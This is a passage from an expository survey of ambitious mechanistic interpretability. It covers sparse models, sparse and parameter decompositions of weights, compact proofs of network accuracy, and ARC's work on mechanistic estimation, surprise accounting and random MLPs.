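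The study concludes that most parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but that count includes all the weights that are zero. The nonzero weights are the difficult part of complete reverse-engineering, and about 85% of those sampled from Gao's model failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the descriptions were too narrow. The most common kind described a single token, and the longer ones rarely went beyond two or three adjacent tokens. They couldn't easily express that a word refers to a person, or that the text is inside an unfinished string. The test covered only weights in MLP layers, and a description that passes identifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes.

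### Sparse models and the ones in use

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference arises because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues concluded that models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody will be able to train a leading model this way.

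One objection is that a network built to be readable may work differently from the networks people use, in which case a complete account of it would explain little about them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao accepted that building new models makes the comparison with earlier circuits harder, but guessed that the techniques could be extended to existing models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he called the need to train special models a downside that the team tolerated because the resulting circuits were so clean.

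His team's first attempt at an extension used bridges, small networks that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. The team put a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP, and trained the bridges and the sparse model together while keeping the dense model fixed. One part of the loss measured how accurately each bridge translated. Two others measured how closely the output matched the dense model's when the early layers came from one model and the later layers from the other. If the output matches wherever the switch happens, the sparse model should be doing roughly the same computation as the dense one at each stage.

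The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. They found the channel that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They also changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had a weaker effect in the right direction. These results show that the bridges can carry a feature between models, but the researchers did not use the bridges to explain a whole dense circuit.

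Indirect evidence also suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Tokens that are hard to predict for one kind are mostly hard for the other, about as consistently as for two dense models with different random starts. This is weak evidence on its own, because networks can reach the same answers by different methods, as the modular-addition networks did with the clock and pizza methods. The bracket mistake is better evidence, because a particular mechanism predicts it and dense models make it too.

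Gao's team hoped to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that recur in dense models. To save computing power, they also suggested bridging a sparse model to an advanced one on only a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception. Both ideas remain proposals. On the current evidence, Gao's reply gives a good reason to study sparse models, but doesn't establish that dense models contain the same circuits.

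Ordinary models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Rewriting trained weights as sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, introduced sparsity after training. Their method replaces a table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables:

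W ≈ AB

Each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs through one column of A and writes to a few outputs through one row of B. A program searches for an A and B that have at most a fixed number of nonzero entries and keep the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² small, where h is a list of the model's real activations. Researchers can then rank the units, remove some, and measure circuits as before.

When the team replaced a single weight matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters, circuits for standard tasks needed fewer edges than with transcoders or a version of parameter decomposition. The reduction came from sparsity, since exact factorizations of a weight matrix from GPT-2 small into dense matrices needed more edges. But each circuit covers only one matrix and leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

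The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small. The loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after they trained the nonzero weights further. A sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. However, about a third of the original number of weights remained, far more than in the sparsest models from Gao's team, and the further training means the explained network is no longer exactly the original. The researchers also warned that the units interact and don't all have a single meaning.

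### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also starts from an ordinary trained network. It splits the network's weights into components that are meant to add up to the original weights. The network should still work when researchers remove the components it doesn't need for a given input.

For example, the toy network that held three features in two neurons has a table W with one column for each feature. W can be written as the sum of three tables, each of which keeps one column and has zeros in the others. When only feature 1 is present, the network gives the right output, (1, 0, 0), with the first table alone, and adding either or both of the other tables doesn't change the output. Standard methods of factorizing W would give at most two pieces, so they could not separate the three features.

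Two versions of the method appeared in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimated how much each component contributed to the output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much computation for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition used much smaller components and tested them by removing random amounts of those that seemed unnecessary. These methods could recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when the mechanisms involved features in superposition or were spread across several neurons, heads or layers. They also found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

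Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the stochastic method to a small language model. They write each table of weights as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a component that reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The remainder, Δ, contains whatever the components miss. A second network predicts how important each component is at each position in the text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The training loss has five terms, which serve four aims:

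- The components should add up to the original weights, so one term penalizes the size of Δ.
- Few components should be necessary at once, so another penalizes the total importance.
- Unnecessary components should be removable in any combination. Two terms compare the original predictions with those after partial removals, one with random removals and one with removals that an opponent chooses to do the most damage.
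- Each component should be simple, so the last term penalizes those that are necessary on many inputs. This discourages the method from merging separate mechanisms into one component.

The main additions to the stochastic method are the opponent and the penalty on frequent use. The opponent matters because two components can push the output in opposite directions, so removing both may leave the output unchanged even though the network uses both. Under the stricter rule, each counts as necessary because removing either one alone changes the output.

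The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embedding matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position. Many had recognizable roles, and components in attention layers often combined several heads. The researchers also used the components to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

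The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the components active and Δ removed, the loss was 2.72, which matches the original model after 82% of its training. With only the necessary components active, the loss was 2.94, which matches the original model after about 12% of its training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder had given a similar figure, 10%, but here the components replaced every attention and MLP table. The comparison is approximate because the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

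The decomposition failed against a strong opponent. On a measure where 0 means the predictions didn't change, the difference from the original predictions was 0.83 when the opponent had 20 steps to improve its choice of removals, and 25.3 when it had 160. The researchers noted that complete resistance might not be desirable. The researcher who commented on Drori's post had also warned that an opponent can sometimes break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. No one has settled how much resistance is enough, so these results don't show how far the components match the model's real mechanisms.

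The components also reached a given loss with fewer active parts than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained both toward the same goal. Some components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

### Reaching larger models

By September 2026, parameter decomposition had been applied to one table of a model with 8 billion parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one table in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They also decomposed all 72 tables of GPT-2 small (counting the attention tables separately). GPT-2 small seems to be the largest language model anyone had decomposed throughout.

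The method learns features of the model's activations and components of its weights together. Each feature has its own component, which is active only when the feature is. The components also have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they belong to, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers of the model.

To test whether the components had clear meanings, the researchers showed a language model four passages that activated one component and one passage that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 62% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Qwen, compared with 20% and 22% for components produced by the method from Bushnaq's team. Yan's team also struggled to get good results with that method on larger models. However, both teams were comparing it with their own methods, and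 Bushnaq's team might have tuned it better.

Cao and colleagues looked for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and found components for most of its known steps. Removing one pair of components from an S-inhibition head suppressed most of the attention that steers the model away from the repeated name. Other components were less specific than expected. One marked the token after any name, while the known mechanism requires marking the token after the name "John".

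To reach this scale, the method drops two of the stricter requirements. The components don't have to add up to the original weights, and the network doesn't have to keep working when some of the inactive components are put back. Cao's team tested both requirements and left them out because their effects were mixed or harmful. Without them, a component that seems unused on some input may in fact be canceling another one.

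## Calculating a network's accuracy from its weights

The tests described so far involve running the network. A stricter test is to predict the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. If an account implies that a network is right 60% of the time, but the network is right 99% of the time, the account has missed something the network relies on. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used this kind of test when they tried to prove a minimum accuracy for networks that combine permutations.

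### Proofs shorter than a full check

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote programs that read a network's weights and return a number b, and proved that the network's true accuracy is always at least b.

They graded each proof by its length and its tightness. Length is the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check the proof. The time researchers spend studying the network doesn't count. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy.

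Anyone can prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy without understanding how it works. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs (64⁴) and counting the right answers gives a perfect bound, but takes a lot of computation. With no computation, the bound is 0%. If the network is run on half of the inputs and gets them all right, its accuracy is at least 50%. Bounds proved this way get tighter only in proportion to the computation done.

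A proof that does better has to use some regularity that covers many inputs at once, so a short proof with a tight bound is evidence of understanding. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross described interpretability as compressing explanations of a model, with proof length as the measure of compression. He also thought proofs would be a good target for automated research. A computer can check and grade a proof, so a program that searches for explanations can't easily get a good grade for a bad explanation, whereas it is hard to know how far to trust a label that a language model writes for a neuron.

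The need for compression grows quickly with the size of the input. Each extra number multiplies the cases by 64, so a network that picked the largest of ten numbers would have about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

### The largest of four numbers

The networks have one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They analyzed one by hand and confirmed that the others work the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 40, 39, 12 and 7, 40 gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none, so the score for 40 is highest.

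The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of it. One of the simpler strategies relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the input 12, 7, 40, 25, the program checks simpler inputs with the same maximum and last number, such as 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25. If the network is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original, because the original's output is a blend of theirs. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This proof takes about 4 million times less work than the full check and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

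Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, shorter proofs also group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations to check it | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
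| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Also replace two tables of weights with cheaper approximations | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much an explanation leaves unexplained. It counts the free parameters, which are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior fully, assuming the explanation is right. Without any explanation, they would have to look up 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Proofs that left fewer free parameters tended to be shorter.

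The correction for shared inputs doubled the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number y, which is either 0 or 1. The first part is 10y and the second is −10y plus a tiny amount that depends on something else, so the sum is always close to 0. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 for the first (at y = 0) and about −10 for the second (at y = 1), which proves only that the sum is at least about −10. Moving the average of the second part, −10y, into the first part before minimizing cancels the two large terms and gives a bound close to 0. A researcher who knows which parts of a network hardly vary can tell where this step will help.

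More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Some proofs treat attention as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Networks that fit this pattern better had higher guaranteed accuracy, although the relationship was loose.

### Errors in the worst case

The shortest proofs lose accuracy because of small effects that the explanation leaves out. For example, a number's position in the list slightly affects the attention it gets. When Gross and colleagues removed this effect, average accuracy rose only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so it hardly matters in practice. But a proof still has to cover the case where these effects take whatever values would harm the network most.

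Such worst cases quickly become unrealistic. Suppose a score contains 100 errors, each +1 or −1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is usually around 10 in size. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a sum of 100. Errors also multiply when one table of weights feeds into another. When the researchers approximated the whole table that determines attention with a single pattern, the error was small. When they instead approximated each of the smaller tables that make it up, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

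They called this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They speculated that there is often no short explanation, at least for humans, of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, it will be harder to prove things about larger and deeper networks, even when researchers understand everything important in them.

Gross was more hopeful about this in his interview with Filan. He was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. Some of the noise can't simply be removed, because it comes from other circuits that do something useful elsewhere. He gave the example of random directions in a high-dimensional space. Almost all of them are nearly at right angles to each other, but confirming this requires checking every pair. Choosing the directions systematically might allow a check that takes less computation. He said he hadn't met a fundamental obstacle to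 larger proofs.

He was also trying to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. A proof would start from the loss that the crosscoder's features imply, then bound how much the crosscoder's reconstruction error could change the output. Doing this separately for every input would save no work, so the proof has to trace the features through the network one at a time and combine the results. This is valid only to the extent that the features' effects add up. Researchers usually leave that assumption unstated when they offer a list of features as a complete account, and attempting the proof would test it.

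The 2024 results come from one-layer networks with no MLP, on a task whose solution is obvious. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks. They showed that the grading works when the explanation is already known.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, funded the work on compact proofs but concluded that guarantees for large networks are unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof has to establish that the unexplained parts of a network contain no hidden structure that matters, and that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros in the long run, although nobody has found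 a reason to expect anything else.

The alternative is to make a best guess, assuming there is no further structure until someone points it out. For π, the guess is one tenth. Unlike a proof, such a guess can change when someone finds new structure. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When Olah and colleagues explained a curve detector by the simpler curve detector that feeds it, they assumed that no other neuron cancels the signal, which a proof would have to show.

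Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied this approach to the network that picks the largest number. He roughly followed the proof that checks inputs with up to three different numbers, but approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. ARC reported that the results were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

ARC now calls the result a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's loss or accuracy deduced from its weights. It contrasts this with sampling, which infers a network's general behavior from its behavior on some examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function of n bits that returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate that the average output is 1. A mechanistic method that starts from an expected average of 0 and has no information about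 the function's structure would return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n, because it counts the hundred known outputs and leaves its estimate for the rest at 0. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the function always gives 1.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, gives the best informal rule. A mechanistic estimator must never rely on unobserved behavior resembling observed behavior, whether in a single neuron or in the whole network. It may run the network on some inputs, even randomly chosen ones, as long as it counts only what it has checked.

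This rule matters for safety because a network that behaves well on every test input could still behave badly on rare ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 1 in 10¹⁸, so random testing would need around 10¹⁸ inputs to measure it. A researcher who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability with about a million inputs and multiply the results.

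### Comparing estimates with random sampling

Some mechanistic estimates are worthless. For example, one could estimate 10% accuracy for any network that chooses among ten answers, without examining the network. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes two ways to judge an estimate. The more practical one compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute.

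If a network is right with probability p, estimating its accuracy by sampling N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For a network with 95.3% accuracy and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.0000045, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many inputs. The guess of 10% has a squared error of 0.73 for this network, while sampling a single random input gives an expected squared error of 0.045.

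A mechanistic estimate passes if it has no more error than sampling with the same amount of computation. One estimate could be close by luck, so the comparison has to average over many networks. Adding random noise to one network's weights can produce these networks with little computation.

ARC conjectures that this is always possible, a claim it calls the matching sampling principle. For every kind of network there should be an estimator that takes three things: the weights, a short explanation of their structure, and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be about as long as the weights themselves. The estimator may use as much computing time as running the network 1/ε² times, and its squared error must be no larger than the error of sampling with that many runs:

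(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

The conjecture as stated has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply state the true average. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, so that each value of c has its own average to estimate. The estimator has to do well on average over random choices of c, and a short explanation can't list the true averages for all of them.

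The argument for the conjecture is that surprising behavior must have a cause. For example, a circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits might output 1 for 49% of inputs, when we would expect 50% without any special structure. Sampling about 10,000 inputs would detect the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, some structure must produce it. Several gates might reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Or it might be that only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case, the explanation is that only ten bits matter, and the estimator uses its time to check the combinations.

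The second case also shows why the conjecture is limited to matching sampling. If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, checking them deliberately is only somewhat better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but neither this expectation nor the conjecture has been proven.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In another version of the conjecture, a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as the weights change, using about as much computing time as training does.

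### Counting surprise in bits

The other way of judging an estimate is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in 2024. It measures how much of a network's performance remains unexpected once someone has an explanation, and counts the explanation's own unexplained details against it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The unit of surprise is the bit, as it was for a language model's loss, so an event with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits of surprise.

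The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A first step is to notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE output now carries log₂(4/3) bits, or about 0.415, and the total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107 bits.

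The circuit also has two halves that feed into the last gate, which is an OR. Where one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern, so the two halves always give opposite outputs. One half is true whenever the other is false, so the circuit's output is always true and no surprise remains. The explanation takes 23 bits: 1 for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pairs of AND and OR gates.

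The designer had chosen one half at random and derived the other from it, so there was no more structure to find. ARC counts a trained network as fully understood when an estimate's total surprise is no higher than the bits of optimization used to select the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks amounts to 10 bits of optimization. When an estimate meets this standard, training accounts for every coincidence that the explanation relies on.

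This definition gives a clear answer on how to treat memorized facts, which caused a disagreement over Casper's challenge. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network if no other explanation has a lower total. The definition's practical weakness is that nobody has an exact way to measure how many bits of optimization a network received in training. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but it may be far too high.

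### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for ambitious interpretability. One family reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. These are recurrent networks. With each number they read, they update a list of activations h:

new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

Here x is the next number, and A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table, C, turns h into a score for each position. The numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.

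The smallest network in the study has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 10 parameters, with 2 in B, 4 in A and 4 in C. With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC set the weights of one version by hand, and it always picks correctly. In effect, it subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result to choose a position. Its input weights are 1 and −1, and its other weights are all 1 or −1. If it reads 2 and then 5, the neurons hold (2, 0) after the first number. At the second number they receive −2 + 5 and 2 − 5, and the ReLU leaves (3, 0). The scores are 3 for the first position and −3 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first.

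The trained network works in the same way, except that its weights are slightly off. Because it uses only ReLUs and has no biases, the difference between its two scores (second minus first) always takes the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. This difference should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

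In four of the six regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough. For example, when both numbers are positive and x₁ is much larger than x₀, the difference is negative as long as a₁ is also larger than a₀. The other two regions lie along the line where x₀ and x₁ are equal. There the coefficients must be almost identical, or the network would give wrong answers for numbers that are close together. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

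The remaining mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian. This leaves two thin wedges, on opposite sides of the origin, where the network is wrong. Together they span about 1/2,048 of a radian. Dividing by the 2π radians in a full circle gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. This took only a few calculations, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs.

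The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in the four easy regions;
- 22 bits for the close match in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thought that 40 bits plausibly matched the optimization in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. It was comfortable calling this a full understanding. The 40 bits are a count, but ARC judged the amount of optimization without measuring it.

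### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking each region separately works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the surprise of checking them all would soon exceed the size of the network.

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, where different regions behave in nearly the same way. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a version with parameters set by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

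The network that defeated ARC has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. Its accuracy is 95.3%. There are too many regions to check even with symmetries, so ARC looked for features instead, as other interpretability researchers would. Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the others, and approximately follow these rules:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

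new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. For the inputs 3, 1, 5, 2, they take these values:

| Number read | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Neuron 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. (If every number so far is negative, both hold 0.)

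Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. Leaving a number out is useful because, if it is the largest, the maximum drops to the second largest. ARC designed a network by hand that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten maxima that leave out one number, and it is right 99% of the time.

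ARC considers this account incomplete, though it would be a success by the standards of most circuit research because it identifies readable features, traces them to the weights and ends with a working replica. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected and unexplained. The replica has more neurons than the trained network, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to its parts. The rules above are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complex neurons. Most importantly, nobody could use this partial account to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy well.

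ARC therefore set the challenge of designing a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, although fully understanding the network in the sense of surprise accounting would be even harder.

Several readers of the announcement tried to explain the network. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right when every number except the two largest is set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy. In this reader's account, the activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number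 came before or after the second largest.

These findings came mostly from watching the network run. Someone asked whether the second account could yield a mechanistic estimate, but that would require deducing its correlations from the weights rather than observing them. The same reader then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. With those fixed, the network becomes linear, and its steps combine into a single table of weights. But each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy has its own table, and the work did not produce an accuracy estimate.

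As of late September 2026, ARC had not announced a solution on its blog. The 2026 overview of ARC's research discusses problems in which the weights have structure that someone must find and describe, and says ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026 it announced results on MLPs with random weights, from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs without running the network. Each number in the input is drawn from a normal distribution.

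The method tracks the distribution of activations through the network, layer by layer. For example, suppose a neuron receives two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, through weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The ReLU of this sum averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the neuron's average output follows from its weights.

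The next layer is harder, because a ReLU's output doesn't follow a normal distribution. It is zero half of the time. The researchers describe such distributions with cumulants, a series of statistics. The first are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how three or more neurons vary together in ways that the covariances don't show. For a normal distribution, all the cumulants beyond the second are zero. The method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

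1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. At each table of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a short sum of polynomials and use it to estimate the new cumulants, up to a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the first cumulant, which is the average.

Width helps because each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, and such sums are approximately normally distributed. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. With K = 3, doubling the width of an already wide network cuts the squared error by a factor of eight.

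They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the best version of the method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 for those with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

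These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to the code, which nobody had seriously tried to optimize.

The advantage is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the small probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much compute as running the network on 5,700 random inputs, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A random sample of 5,700 inputs would usually contain no such event. ARC wants this kind of estimate for catastrophic failures, and it works here because the method calculates the size of the tail from a formula instead of counting examples.

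### What stands in the way of trained networks

The result depends on the network being wide, shallow and random. Approximation errors pass from layer to layer, and the researchers conjecture that the squared error grows with depth roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get very deep. In narrow networks, the higher cumulants don't shrink fast enough, and tracking more of them can make the estimate worse. It is unknown whether a method can match sampling to any desired accuracy at a fixed width.

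Training is the most important obstacle. The method keeps only the low-order cumulants, which is safe when the weights are random, but training can make particular high-order ones large. Suppose two neurons independently output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third always outputs their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only averages and covariances would treat all three neurons as independent. Tracking third-order cumulants would reveal the dependence, but a similar rule can involve any number of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has more than 4 billion combinations of four, counting every order and repetition, so an estimator can't simply compute every fourth-order cumulant.

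ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and to update that advice after every step of training. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, in which the random network at the start of training is the base case and the update is the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

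Recurrent networks such as those in AlgZoo pose a further problem because they apply the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random ones to be much harder than random MLPs. Real data are also difficult because the method needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn the distribution of inputs from examples because the data have not been shaped to look good to testers, as a trained model may have been.

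ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random MLPs. Better estimates would help with the base case but provide little evidence about complete reverse-engineering, because a random network contains no learned algorithm to discover. The trained networks in AlgZoo do contain learned algorithms, and ARC's understanding of them reaches its limit somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters.

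### An explanation no person can read

ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Finding features in the 432-parameter network was a warm-up exercise in the usual style. ARC wants an algorithm that finds and uses explanations without human involvement. It expects most networks to contain mathematical structure too complex for a human to understand fully. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as the estimator can use it.

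Such an explanation could be complete in three of the four senses given at the start, covering all the parts, inputs and performance, without answering any question a person would think of asking. Researchers could use it to answer questions posed as quantities to estimate, such as the probability of a certain kind of output. To find out whether a model plans ahead, they would first have to define planning as something the estimator can calculate.

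Others see the same work as a way to make interpretability more precise. A summary of ARC researcher Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* presents the principle as a welcome, clear goal for a field whose earlier goals included "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

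The comparison with sampling is unusually hard to pass by accident, and anyone can run it. That makes it a better measure of progress than loss recovered, which changes with the choice of ablation. But an explanation can fail the comparison and still be useful to researchers. For example, the explanation of five neurons in the 432-parameter network is a discovery about how the network works, but it doesn't count as progress on this measure until someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy.

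## Arguments that complete understanding is out of reach

The network that ARC failed to fully understand has 432 parameters. A network with a terabyte of weights, at two bytes each, is more than a billion times larger. Critics of ambitious interpretability doubt that better methods will ever close such a gap. Some argue that no person could grasp a faithful account of such a large network. Others argue that no method could reliably find one, or that researchers would find many and have no way to choose between them.

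### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers have conflicting goals, because they want a description of a huge model to be both highly detailed and short enough for a person to work with. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

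Skeptics also point to the effort that larger models require. In 2023, DeepMind researchers searched Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, for the parts that carry out one task. The search took months, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

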